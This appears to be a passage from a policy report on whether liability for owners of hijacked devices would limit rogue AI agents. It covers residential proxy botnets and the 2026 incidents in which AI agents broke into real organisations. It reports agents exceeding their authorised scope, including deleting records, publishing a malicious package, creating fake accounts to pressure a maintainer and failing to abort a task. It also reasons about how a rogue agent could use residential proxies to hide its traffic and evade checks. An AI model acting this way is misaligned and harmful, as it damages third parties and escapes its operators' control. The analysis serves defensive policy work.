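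The Popa botnet used both hidden code and preloaded devices, relaying traffic for four years through TV boxes and apps for watching pirated films and sport. In June 2026 several security firms linked it to the proxy platform NetNut, and on July 2 the FBI announced it had seized hundreds of NetNut's domains, as Krebs on Security reported in *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (2026). Google Threat Intelligence Group estimates in *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) that the network had at least 2 million devices.

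NetNut's owner, Alarum, disputes that account. It said that its SDKs merely share bandwidth, that it takes users' consent seriously, and that "botnet" is the wrong word. A NetNut executive who had helped create Popa said he had sold the code years earlier and had no control over how others used it. But Synthient, which tracks proxy services, recorded traffic from NetNut's customers leaving through devices that ran Popa. This is strong evidence that NetNut was using those devices, though it does not show who put the software on each one or what the devices' owners had agreed to.

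Owners can remove an app, but they first have to know that it is the problem. Companies that run app stores can search for proxy code much more easily. *Your IP, Their Traffic* (Corrons and Rubín, 2026) cites researchers at the security firm Spur, who examined more than 6,000 apps for LG and Samsung televisions and found proxy SDKs in roughly a third. Both manufacturers have since moved to ban such apps. Waiting for developers to remove the code does not seem to work. Clark and colleagues rechecked 212 apps from their collection of known proxy apps, and their classifier still put about 66 percent in the same proxy family.

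Some people knowingly share their connection for a small payment, so their devices are not hijacked. Hardening makes no difference here, because a fully updated laptop relays traffic as well as a neglected one. Many of these owners probably do not understand what they have agreed to, though. In a US survey that Corrons and Rubín report, 17.2 percent of respondents said they used an app that rewarded them for sharing bandwidth, but only 8.8 percent of all respondents could correctly say how residential proxies work. After an explanation, 76.5 percent said they would be concerned about strangers using their connection.

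Liability could affect this group more than it affects the owners of infected boxes. Somebody who earns a few dollars from an app can easily delete it, and has good reason to if a lawsuit might follow. But Buterin's rule applies to equipment that an AI "takes over", which may not describe a connection that its owner rented out. A legislature that wanted to reduce the supply of rented connections would have to cover them explicitly.

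IPIDEA, Popa and XCPE all relied mainly on apps or preloaded software. Stricter rules for manufacturers and app stores would probably have kept more devices out of these three networks than a rule requiring owners to install updates.

### How large the pools are

Mi, Feng and colleagues carried out the first large study, *Resident Evil* (2019). They bought access to proxy services, sent requests through them to their own websites, and recorded the more than six million IP addresses from which the requests arrived. The proxy companies said that the devices' owners had joined willingly, but the researchers found that many of the proxies ran on devices that attackers had probably compromised, including smart-home equipment. *Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024) collected addresses the same way.

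More recent counts come mainly from security companies. Bitsight published one in *The Symbiosis of Residential Proxy Services and Malware Ecosystems*, and Lumen, which runs a large part of the internet's long-distance network, published another. IPinfo, a company that tracks IP addresses, supplied figures to iTnews for its article *AI data hunger feeding a shadowy proxy ecosystem*.

| Source | What it counted | Number |
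|---|---|---|
| Mi and colleagues, 2019 | Addresses collected during the study | More than 6 million |
| Bitsight, 2026 | Exit points over 55 days | 53 million |
| iTnews, from IPinfo's data | Addresses over 90 days, six providers | Nearly 79 million |
| Lumen | Addresses per day in more than 30 malicious networks | Nearly 20 million |
| Oxylabs | Addresses it advertises | More than 175 million |

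The studies covered different services for different lengths of time, so these numbers do not show that the pools have grown thirteenfold since 2019. Most of the studies also count IP addresses rather than devices. A home's address can change overnight, and a phone may use home, office and mobile connections on the same day, as Silent Push's *How Peer2Profit and Astroproxy Turn Your Bandwidth Into Someone Else's Product* points out. One phone can therefore be counted several times in a long study. Counting addresses can also understate the number of devices, since several infected devices in one home usually share an address.

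Adding up different companies' pools would inflate the total further, because the pools overlap. In IPinfo's data, 46 percent of addresses appeared in more than one provider's pool at the same time, and one appeared in 101. As with the open model servers, the daily counts are more useful. They suggest that the malicious networks offer up to about 20 million addresses a day, and the largest single services one or two million.

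Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for the share of owners who don't know they are taking part. Bitsight found that 15 percent of the addresses also showed signs of active malware and 13 percent showed signs of "riskware", software that is not clearly malicious but can do harm. Neither figure measures consent, since the malware might be on a laptop while the proxy runs on a phone whose owner signed up for it. A hidden SDK might also enrol an owner without their knowledge and without being detected as malware, so the share of unwitting owners could be much higher than 15 percent.

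GreyNoise found that traffic from Indian addresses fell by 34 percent at night, which suggests that the devices are in real homes, where people switch off their computers when they go to bed. GreyNoise concludes that the owners are victims, but people who knowingly rent out their connection also turn off their computers at night.

Corrons and Rubín counted active users of programs from 18 proxy providers on Windows computers that their company protects. Bright Data had about 1.47 million, Hola 664,000 and NetNut 474,000. The count leaves out televisions, phones, routers and SDKs inside other apps, which accounted for most of the devices in the year's largest takedowns. Hardening Windows computers would also miss these sources.

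### What an AI agent could do with a home address

An agent on a hijacked or rented GPU server usually has a data-centre IP address, which websites treat as suspicious. A residential proxy would let it open accounts that appear to belong to different households. To keep using an account, it would want the same address every time, because frequent changes of address also look suspicious. Parr (2026), in *How Static ISP Proxies Make Fraud Harder to Detect*, describes proxies with a fixed address for this purpose. These often run on servers in data centres, using addresses registered to a consumer internet provider, so securing home devices would not remove them.

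Proxies could also help an agent pay with a stolen card. Banks and shops often check whether a buyer's IP address matches the location they expect, and some proxy services let customers choose an address in a particular city, so the agent could appear to be shopping from the cardholder's home town. It would still need to obtain the card, and a residential IP address would not help if a company asked for a passport or a live video of the customer's face.

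Criminals and spies already use proxies to hide where their attacks come from. In one week of January 2026, Google saw more than 550 threat groups using the IPIDEA proxy network, including groups from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Help Net Security, *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*). In one week of June, it saw 316 groups using suspected NetNut devices. These groups used the devices to enter victims' systems, connect to their own servers, and try common passwords on many accounts. Clark and colleagues describe how the Russian group Midnight Blizzard used residential proxies in this way to break into a Microsoft test system, from which it reached corporate email. An AI agent could send the same requests through the same proxies.

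The proxy hides the agent only from the computer it connects to. The company that owns the agent's server can still see that the graphics processors are in use and that the server is making outgoing connections. A laboratory that monitors its own machines well would therefore have a chance to notice a rogue agent running on them, even one that uses proxies.

An agent cannot run its model on residential proxies, because a customer pays to send traffic through a device and normally gets no control over it. The operators of XCPE had that control, but mostly over TV boxes, which are too weak to run the model. Sending the 119 GB model from Palisade's experiment through a proxy would cost about $476 at Oxylabs' advertised price, so an agent would do better to use proxies only for logins and commands.

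An attacker can sometimes use a proxy to reach more valuable machines. The operators of the Kimwolf botnet rented proxy connections and used them to get past routers' firewalls and reach other devices on the same home networks. They infected more than 2 million devices, according to Krebs on Security's *Who Operates the Badbox 2.0 Botnet?* (2026). Many of the larger proxy providers have since blocked this kind of access, but resellers have been slower. Kimwolf targeted Android devices, but an agent with the same access might look for a gaming PC that could run a small model. Nobody has reported an agent doing this. Owners could make it much harder by keeping untrusted TV boxes on a separate network.

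A criminal can get access to a proxy service more easily than a rogue agent that has no money or identity of its own. Some sellers check their customers. *Shining Light into the Tunnel* describes gaining access to PacketStream and IPRoyal but failing at Honeygain because of its strict background checks. A rogue agent that could not pay or pass such a check would have to steal someone else's account, find a less careful reseller, or hijack devices to build its own pool, and hardening hinders only the last of these.

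There is fairly good evidence that AI developers' demand for data supports this market. Corrons and Rubín name AI data collection among the legitimate business uses of proxies. *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs on Security, 2026) lists mass scraping for AI projects among the main sources of unwanted proxy traffic. But the proxy hides the customer, so a heavily scraped website often has to guess that an AI company is responsible.

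Proxy companies also want AI agents as customers. Oxylabs sells a browser for agents and explains how to connect its services to AI models. This shows that the company expects lawful agents to use its products, but it is little evidence of where the addresses come from. Google found that XCPE devices routinely downloaded an SDK from AppSalt, also known as Honeygain, which Oxylabs owns. That finding alone doesn't show that a particular agent's traffic passed through one of those hijacked boxes.

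The evidence that criminally directed agents use residential proxies is circumstantial. Hundreds of criminal and state-backed groups use these pools, and some such groups use AI tools to help with attacks, so at least one agent's traffic has very likely passed through a hijacked TV box. There appears to be no public record of a rogue agent renting or building a residential proxy pool. A rogue agent would presumably want one, because a home IP address removes obstacles it would otherwise face.

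## Break-ins by AI agents in 2026 and what would have stopped them

AI agents broke into real organizations' systems several times in 2026. These cases help test the second link of the chain, because for most of them we can ask whether ordinary care by the machine's owner would have kept the agent out.

Whether hardening would have stopped a break-in depends mainly on the kind of weakness. Routine hardening deals with open services, weak passwords and known flaws. Nobody can patch a flaw that is still unknown, but isolating the machine can limit the damage. Leaked login details mattered as much as any of these in 2026. Even a strong password is useless once someone has posted it on a public page, and the person who posts it is often a customer or supplier rather than the machine's owner.

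### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI ran the agents that entered Hugging Face in July, as part of a test of how well its models could attack computer systems. An internal research model did most of the work, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. According to OpenAI, the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their test tasks. They wanted data and did not need Hugging Face's computing power. They ran commands on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private collections of code.

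The break-in began with login details that Hugging Face's users had exposed, including 14 sets that one agent found in a single public dataset. The agents then exploited flaws in the software that processes datasets uploaded to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms that the attack came through this software and reports that the company has fixed the flaws. The agents had discovered these flaws on their own, so Hugging Face apparently had no published fix to install.

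Reasonable care would still have helped. Users could have kept their login details private, and Hugging Face could have searched its public datasets for working login details and cancelled them. A company that processes strangers' files can also expect some to be malicious. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends the long-established precautions of isolating anything that runs code, giving each account only the permissions it needs, and making login details expire quickly. Stricter isolation might have confined the agents to one server with little worth stealing. Instead, they went from running code on a single server to having administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

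Those hours fell on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day. The company caught the intrusion itself and had cancelled some of the stolen login details before OpenAI got in touch.

The same incident included a much simpler break-in, at a customer of Modal, a company that rents out computing power. Modal's chief technology officer told Reuters that the customer had published a service that let anyone on the internet run code (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). An OpenAI agent took full control of the customer's rented environment and used it as a relay and a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Modal's own platform remained secure. A login requirement would probably have kept the agent out, but the agents were resourceful enough that they might well have found another relay.

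### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins by Claude models during tests. The models exploited only basic weaknesses, such as poor passwords and services that required no login.

In the case with the most serious impact, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to have the same name as the exercise's fictional target. The model obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to Anthropic's later assessment, it also deleted records.

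Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. Only one system leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter that company's database. The owners of the other 14 had apparently isolated them well enough to protect themselves, but one careless owner was enough to let the agent break in.

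Mythos 5 spent most of the session trying to open the account it needed to publish the package. At one point it tried and failed to get money for a phone number. Routine account checks by online services therefore delayed the agent longer than its victim's security did.

An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets before it got into one company's web application, where login details were visible on a public page and the software had a well-known type of flaw. The owner could easily have prevented this break-in, but an agent that fails at one company can try the next. If one target in 9,000 has a weakness the agent can use, an agent that tries 9,000 targets has about a 63 percent chance of finding at least one weak target. If owners fix half of the weak targets, the chance falls to 39 percent, and the agent can bring it back to 63 percent by trying 18,000. The one-in-9,000 rate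 is only a rough guide because it comes from a single success. Still, scanning takes so little effort that doubling the search would probably not deter an agent.

In the fourth incident, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. By September, Anthropic had made only a preliminary assessment of the incident and did not consider it more severe than the others.

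### Precautions on the operator's side

The people running the tests had the simplest way to prevent all four incidents. Anthropic believes that none would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

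Anthropic found that the misuse filters it ships with Claude Fable 5 would also have blocked the three break-ins it studied in depth. It then replayed parts of the Mythos 5 session with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but 40 percent of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

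By applying these precautions once, a developer can protect every company its agents might otherwise attack. It is therefore better to pressure developers than thousands of potential victims, at least for accidents of this kind. Criminals don't want to restrain the agents they direct, so victims' own security matters much more against those agents.

Other developers have had similar accidents. Axios notes that Meta's models also hacked real systems during testing before release, and the Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* reported in September that Google's had done the same. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a case at the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The institute says that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created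 fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, but that no harm resulted. Hardening a device would not have prevented that attempt, because it targeted a person's judgment.

### Criminals who borrow other people's models

In October, Priti More and Susmit Yenkar of the security company Symantec described an agent built to run on AI models that other people had left open to the internet. Poireault (2026) reports in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* that the agent's instructions allowed it to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. It was meant to look for new targets, steal login details, install software that mines cryptocurrency, and reinfect machines whose owners had cleaned them.

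Symantec obtained these instructions because the criminals sent them to a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service. The decoy did not carry them out, so the instructions show what the criminals wanted the agent to do, but not whether it installed a miner on anybody's machine. A day later, the decoy received a mining script from a different address. According to *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026), the script appeared to be meant for camera servers.

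The agent is designed to do its reasoning on different machines from the ones it attacks. For the reasoning, it looks for open model servers and for gateways through which a company's staff use a paid AI service. This saves the criminals money, keeps them anonymous and avoids bans on their own accounts. Requiring a login would keep them out of an open server, but they also use stolen access keys, which work from any computer, so owners would have to protect those keys as well.

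Others have recorded agents running on other people's models. On June 12, the security company Sysdig observed an attacker using someone else's exposed model to direct an automated hacking tool. In March, Zenity Labs, which also studies attacks on AI systems, found attackers doing much the same with a collection of more than 150 hacking tools. In one case the attackers had a real target, but Zenity's sensors blocked the attempt.

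In May, Sysdig documented another attacker whose agent reached internal data through a single flaw that was already in the public catalogue. Patching quickly is meant to prevent this kind of break-in, provided the owner has had time to install a fix.

Many criminals don't need to use a model on a stranger's server. Trend Micro obtained 200 session logs from a Russian-speaking criminal who used Google's Gemini command-line tool in March and April to run a botnet, crack passwords and break into online shops. The model behind that tool runs on Google's computers, so better passwords would have protected some of the shops without depriving the agent of the computing power it used to reason. Even losing the botnet's control server would have been a small setback, since everything needed to rebuild it fitted into three text files totalling about 5 KB.

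### The cases compared

The table sets out the best-documented cases. "Reasonable care" means measures that the owner could have taken without knowing about the attack in advance.

| Agent and operator | Machine entered | Weakness | What the machine provided | Would reasonable care have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, in a test | Hugging Face's servers | Leaked logins, then unknown flaws | Data and more logins | Perhaps; it would have limited the damage |
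| The same agents | A Modal customer's rented environment | Open service | Relay and base for attacks | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in Anthropic's test | A company with the fictional target's name | Basic weaknesses | Data | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5, in Anthropic's test | A security company's scanner and database | Login details exposed to untested software | Data | Yes |
| Anthropic's internal research model, in a test | A company found by scanning | Exposed logins and a well-known type of flaw | Access to its systems | Yes |
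| A criminal's agent seen by Sysdig in June | An exposed model server | Open service | Computing power | Yes |
| The criminals' agent found by Symantec | Symantec's decoy | Open service, left open on purpose | Nothing; the agent wanted computing power | Yes, for a real server of this kind |

Owners could have prevented most of the break-ins in the table with measures that security staff have recommended for decades. But the sample is small, and the way the cases came to light probably makes hardening look more effective than it is.

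Symantec's decoy recorded more than 127,000 requests, but it imitated an open service, so it attracted people looking for open services. It cannot measure how many agents get in through unknown flaws elsewhere. The test cases have a different bias. The laboratories had given the models a task and switched off the usual safeguards, so the agents chose targets that might help with the task. A rogue agent trying to survive might choose quite different machines, such as GPU servers.

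Many cases are also missing from the table. The two victims Anthropic reached about its first three incidents had not noticed the intrusions. If Anthropic had not gone back through its records, people might never have learned that an AI agent was responsible. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers further malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table's seven rows show that agents exploit ordinary carelessness, but they are far too few to estimate what fraction of break-ins hardening would prevent.

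That fraction may also shrink. The OpenAI agents started with leaked logins, then found new flaws when they needed them. If owners fix the easy weaknesses, the most capable agents can respond by finding more new flaws, while weaker ones may be unable to get in. Hardening would then work best against the least dangerous agents.

### Where the agents' models ran

None of the agents in the table is known to have copied its model to a hijacked machine and kept itself running there. Anthropic says Claude did not copy itself out in any of its first three incidents. OpenAI's models worked from the company's own test environment, so OpenAI could stop them by shutting down the jobs and restricting access to the weights. In Palisade's experiments, agents did copy a model from server to server, but only on machines the researchers had prepared for them.

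In these cases, the laboratories testing the rogue agents therefore supplied the computing power for the agents' reasoning. Perfect security at Hugging Face would have protected its data but would not have reduced the number of GPUs the agents had.

The June case that Sysdig observed comes closer to an agent running on hijacked computing power, since the reasoning took place on somebody else's machine. But a human attacker had set it up and presumably ran the hacking tool from another computer. If the owner had closed the server to outsiders, the attacker would have lost access to it but could have switched to one of the thousands of others that are open on any given day.

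## How strong an incentive liability gives an owner to secure a device

Owners could have kept AI agents out of most of the machines the agents entered in 2026 by taking ordinary care. Liability can lead owners to take that care only if they expect to save more in damages than they spend on security.

### The owner's decision

An owner who thinks only about money will harden a device if

$$C < (p_0 - p_1) \times \min(D, W)$$

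*C* is the yearly cost of hardening, including the owner's time. The owner's chance of having to pay damages in a given year is *p₀* without hardening and *p₁* with it. *D* is the damages a court would order, and *W* is the most the owner can pay. The formula uses the smaller of *D* and *W* because a court cannot collect money the owner does not have.

*p₁* depends on whether a careful owner still has to pay, which Buterin left open. Suppose hardening stops half of all hijackings. If owners must pay regardless of care, hardening halves their expected bill. If the law excuses owners who took reasonable precautions, hardening removes the whole bill, even though the device may still be hijacked. The more lenient rule therefore gives owners a stronger reason to harden their devices, provided they can tell what counts as reasonable.

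The formula shows that the law gives a household only a very weak reason to secure a device. Real owners will not do this calculation, however. A news story about a family losing its savings over a hacked router might frighten some people into buying new routers, and many others would never hear of the law.

### A household and two companies

Suppose that an AI causes a catastrophe once a decade, using a million of the world's billion home devices. A given device then has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of taking part. If investigators trace one owner in ten and a family has $50,000 to lose, its expected cost is

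$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \$50{,}000 = \$0.50 \text{ a year}$$

An $80 router that lasts five years costs $16 a year, which is 32 times the 50-cent incentive from liability. Even a free update is barely worth the effort, because 50 cents pays for only a minute and a half of work by an owner who values their time at $20 an hour.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on some of them. If only 100 million devices are weak enough to hijack, each of their owners faces ten times the risk, which raises the expected cost to $5. If investigators could also trace every owner, the expected cost would be $50, and the new router would be worth buying. But tracing every owner after an attack that used a million devices seems unrealistic.

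The family's incentive is also tiny compared with the harm. If the catastrophe does $1 trillion of damage, each of the million devices accounts for $1 million of it, so the expected damage per device is $100 a year. The family faces half a percent of that. Making the catastrophe ten times worse would not change the family's decision, because the family can't lose more than its $50,000.

A large company has much more to lose. Suppose there are two million GPU servers in the world, each catastrophe uses 100 of them, and a company with $1 billion in assets owns 1,000. The chance that a given catastrophe uses at least one of the company's servers is about 5 percent, or 0.5 percent a year if there is one catastrophe a decade. Suppose also that investigators can trace 80 percent of the companies involved, since companies keep records and have registered addresses. If a traced company loses all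 its assets, the expected cost is $4 million a year. Hardening that halves the risk would save $2 million a year, enough to pay about ten security engineers.

That is $4,000 per server, compared with 50 cents for the home device. The server is less likely than the home device to take part in a catastrophe, but the company responds more because one hijacked server puts all the company's assets at risk and because one security team can protect all 1,000 servers.

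A small company with GPU servers has an incentive closer to the household's. On the same assumptions, a start-up with four servers and $5 million in assets would face an expected cost of only $80 a year. Its servers are just as useful to an AI agent as the large company's, and probably less well protected. A large company could also put its servers into a subsidiary with only $10 million in assets, cutting its expected cost from $4 million to $40,000. Liability for catastrophes alone would therefore mainly lead large, visible companies to secure their machines, and would do little to secure small companies' GPU servers.

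### Ways to strengthen the incentive

The law could also make owners liable for ordinary harm. Suppose criminals hijack one weak router in ten each year and do $100 of damage with each. If one owner in ten is traced, this liability adds $1 to the household's expected cost, twice as much as liability for the catastrophe adds. But few victims would go to court over $100, so the law would need a cheap way to combine many small claims.

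A fixed penalty for leaving a device insecure can apply without a catastrophe, and without anyone having to trace the owner after one. An internet provider could check whether a customer's router still accepts its factory password, and the owner could face a $20 fine for ignoring a warning. With a 90 percent chance of detection, the expected fine is $18 a year, more than the $16 for a new router. The fine works because it is likely, even though it is far smaller than the family's savings. However, fines can only cover weaknesses that somebody can check from outside, and many people would object to their provider testing their devices.

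Liability gives a manufacturer a stronger incentive than a household to secure devices, and the manufacturer can do so at a much lower cost per device. For example, a company might have $500 million in assets and a million routers in use. Under the assumptions used for households, each catastrophe would use about 1,000 of those routers, and their share of the damage would bankrupt the company. If the courts always held it responsible, its expected cost would be $50 million a year, or $50 per router, which is a hundred times the household's. A security update that costs $2 million to write and test comes to $2 per router.

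American policymakers have argued for decades about using liability to encourage better security. *Design questions in the software liability debate* (Messieh, 2024) traces the renewed interest in holding software vendors liable for insecure products to the 2023 US National Cybersecurity Strategy. The latest push targets AI companies and their customers rather than the owners of hijacked devices. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that in October 2026 several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, arguing that this would give the companies more reason to combat attacks by rogue agents.

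Internet providers could also be made liable, because they can warn or disconnect thousands of customers at once. But a provider that pays for the harm done by its customers' infected devices, and loses little by disconnecting a household, might cut off many harmless households to be safe.

### Insurance

Insurance can turn a remote risk into a yearly bill. An owner who has no idea how likely a lawsuit is can still see that requiring a second login step would lower the premium by $500. An insurer can also refuse to cover a company that leaves its servers open to the internet.

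However, insurance does not make a weak incentive strong. If a household's expected cost is 50 cents, an insurer can't offer it a discount of more than about 50 cents for a new router. Compulsory insurance could do more, because it would raise the amount available to pay victims. With $1 million of cover in place of the family's $50,000, the expected payment rises to $10 a year. That is still less than the price of the router, but somewhat better tracing would make the router worth buying.

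Car accidents happen at different times, so insurers can use premiums from careful drivers to pay for the accidents of others. A catastrophe that used a million insured devices would produce all its claims at once. If one owner in ten were traced and each had $1 million of cover, the claims would total $100 billion. Insurers would probably exclude such an event or limit what they pay, unless a government took on part of the risk.

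It is hard to tell whether insurers' security requirements reduce claims. Companies that meet the requirements may well make fewer claims, but they also tend to have larger security teams and more careful managers, so they might have made fewer claims anyway. A convincing study would follow similar companies, only some of which had to meet a new requirement. Such studies seem scarce, so it would be unwise to rely on insurers to turn a liability law into better security.

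### The American shift to chip cards

The closest measured precedent comes from payment cards. Criminals used to counterfeit cards by copying the data on the magnetic stripe. A chip prevents this by generating a new code for every payment, but only if the shop's terminal can read the chip. American shops had little reason to buy chip-reading terminals, because the bank that issued the card usually bore the loss from counterfeits.

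The card networks changed this with a private rule, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City describes in a study of its effects. From October 1, 2015, a shop without a chip terminal had to bear the loss if the customer's bank had issued a chip card. The bank still paid if both sides had adopted chips or neither had. The networks had announced the change three to four years earlier.

Shops responded, but slowly. Visa (2019) counted 392,000 merchant locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015, about 8 percent of the total implied by its later figures. Visa (2018) gives a count from the years between, and PYMNTS's *Visa Finds Counterfeit Fraud Is Down 52 Percent* gives an earlier one.

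| Date | Locations accepting chips | Share of locations | Fall in counterfeit fraud at upgraded merchants | Fall at all merchants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | 392,000 | About 8% | – | – |
| End of 2016 | 1.81 million | 39% | 52% | 14% |
| March 2018 | 2.9 million | 63% | 76% | Not given |
| June 2019 | 3.7 million | 80% | 87% | 62% |

The fraud figures come from slightly earlier months than the location counts, and their starting points also differ a little.

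The gap between the last two columns at the end of 2016 suggests that criminals moved to shops that had not upgraded. Merchants with chip terminals then handled 49 percent of payments. If they had also started with 49 percent of counterfeit fraud, their 52 percent drop would have cut the national total by about 25 percent. The total fell by only 14 percent, so counterfeit fraud at the remaining shops must have risen by more than a fifth. This calculation is rough because many shops upgraded during the year, but it fits the worry that hardening some devices sends attackers to others.

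The longer record for debit cards is less encouraging. The Kansas City Fed found that counterfeit fraud on networks such as Visa and Mastercard fell from 9.0 cents per $100 of in-person spending in 2015 to 6.6 cents in 2017, then rose to 9.1 cents in 2021. On the smaller networks where cardholders usually enter a PIN, it rose at first but had fallen from 3.2 to 1.7 cents by 2021. Counterfeit fraud in Australia and France was about 0.1 cents per $100.

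Visa's figures don't necessarily conflict with these, since they include credit cards and stop in 2019. Part of the explanation may be that American cards kept their magnetic stripes. Criminals can copy a stripe onto a counterfeit card with a deliberately damaged chip, and a modern terminal may read the stripe instead. A hardened device that still accepts an old, insecure login method has the same weakness.

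Fraud also grew online, where the chip doesn't prevent it. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018) estimates that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Total fraud therefore rose by about $400 million in the first full year of the new rule.

People were shopping online more, so a rise in online fraud does not by itself show that criminals moved there. Hayashi (2025) accounts for this in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States After the Migration to Chip* by dividing remote debit fraud by remote spending. On the larger networks, the rate rose by 2.6 cents per $100 in the two years before the shift and by less than 2 cents in the two years after it. By contrast, many other countries saw a sharp rise when they adopted chips.

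Hayashi suggests that American criminals had less reason to move online because they could still commit fraud in shops, and that American companies already had fairly good online defences. If the first explanation is right, substitution was modest partly because the hardening was incomplete. A programme that succeeded in depriving attackers of hijacked devices should therefore lead to more substitution.

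By 2023, remote payments accounted for 54.3 percent of debit fraud losses and counterfeit cards for 17.5 percent, according to the Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*, which covers cards from larger banks. Total losses rose from 7.8 cents per $100 in 2011 to 17.6 cents in 2023. The chip may have prevented a good deal of additional fraud, but it did not bring the total down.

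The shift shows that liability can get millions of small businesses to buy safer equipment. Visa said that 82 percent of the merchants that had installed chip terminals by the end of 2016 were small or medium-sized. But the conditions were unusually favourable. Fraud was frequent, and the card networks charged the loss to the shop automatically, without a lawsuit. An early Kansas City Fed study found that merchants' loss rate on in-person signature payments rose sixfold after the change. A shopkeeper could see the cost on a statement and knew which machine to buy.

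The owner of a hijacked router would have none of these advantages. The harm falls on strangers, the owner may never have to pay for it, and no single purchase guarantees protection from a lawsuit. Even with their better incentive, a fifth of American storefronts did not accept chips almost four years after the deadline. Banks were also issuing hundreds of millions of chip cards at the time, so liability was not the only reason the other shops began accepting them. The chip-card shift is therefore better evidence for the effect of frequent, automatic charges than for the effect of the rare lawsuits that Buterin's proposal would produce.

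### Europe's new liability for manufacturers

The European Union is about to test liability on manufacturers. Its *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes them pay for harm from a defective product even if they were not at fault. It replaces a 1985 law and counts software as a product, including AI systems and the software built into a router. The rules apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Member states have to put the directive into effect through national law, and Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that Germany's new rules cover apps, software and AI systems from that day.

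Several provisions fit hijacked devices well. A security weakness can make a product defective, and the manufacturer can't reduce its liability on the grounds that a hacker exploited the weakness. The manufacturer also stays liable for missing security updates as long as it can supply them, but it may escape liability if it issues an update and the owner doesn't install it. This gives manufacturers a reason to make updates install automatically, or at least to issue them, but it puts no liability on the careless owner.

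If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer. If there is no importer or authorized representative in the EU, the company that stores and ships the product can be liable instead. This could matter for products like the TV boxes that Videostrong sold with a backdoor. An importer that might have to pay for the damage has a reason to check what it buys, though even Google's tests missed the hidden code in those boxes.

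The directive covers only some of the harm that a hijacked device can do:

| Harm | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognized psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to an individual's property | Yes, except the defective product itself and property used only for work |
| Destruction of an individual's private files | Yes, unless they can recover them at no cost |
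| Destruction of files used for work | No |
| Theft of money without any injury or damage | No |
| A leak of personal data | No, though privacy law may apply |

Companies cannot claim for their own losses under these rules, so most of what AI agents did in 2026, such as copying Hugging Face's code or entering company databases, would have cost a device manufacturer nothing. The same limit applies to AI products. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses.

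The directive would cover a catastrophe that killed or injured people, and it forbids any cap on damages. Victims would still have to link their injuries to a particular defective product, which is difficult when a million devices took part. If the technical evidence is too complex for a victim to prove the link, a court may require the victim to show only that it is likely. It is unclear whether a court would find that one brand of router was a likely cause of a catastrophe. Manufacturers can also defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the flaw with the knowledge available at the time. This would often protect them when an AI agent finds a new kind of weakness.

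The new rules do not apply to devices already on the market, which stay under the 1985 law. For new devices, a victim generally has ten years from the product's first sale to start a claim. A router still running in its eleventh year may be easier to hijack than ever, but its manufacturer faces almost no liability for it.

The directive could show whether liability makes manufacturers support their products for longer. Researchers could compare how quickly a company fixes flaws in products sold before and after the starting date, or in Europe and elsewhere. But many products run the same software everywhere, so an improvement made for Europe may also reach products sold elsewhere. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also complicates the comparison because it regulates the same products directly. Its reporting duties began in September 2026 (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*,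 2026). The Commission has to evaluate the directive by December 2030, but even then it would be hard to attribute a fall in the number of vulnerable devices to liability alone.

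## What past device-security programmes achieved

Nobody appears to have measured how hijacking rates change when the law makes owners pay for harm done with their hijacked devices. But internet providers, researchers and governments have tried many other ways to get insecure devices cleaned up or fixed. Some of these attempts had a comparison group, so they give a rough idea of what a liability rule could achieve.

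The results depend heavily on what people counted. Exposure is the number of devices an attacker could misuse, infection is the number that attackers control, and attacks are what they do with those devices. A fall in one measure may not bring an equal fall in the next.

### Quarantine by internet providers

Mirai is a family of malware that has hijacked cameras, video recorders and home routers since 2016, often by trying factory passwords. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), Çetin, Gañán and colleagues worked with a European internet provider that has several million customers to test ways of removing it.

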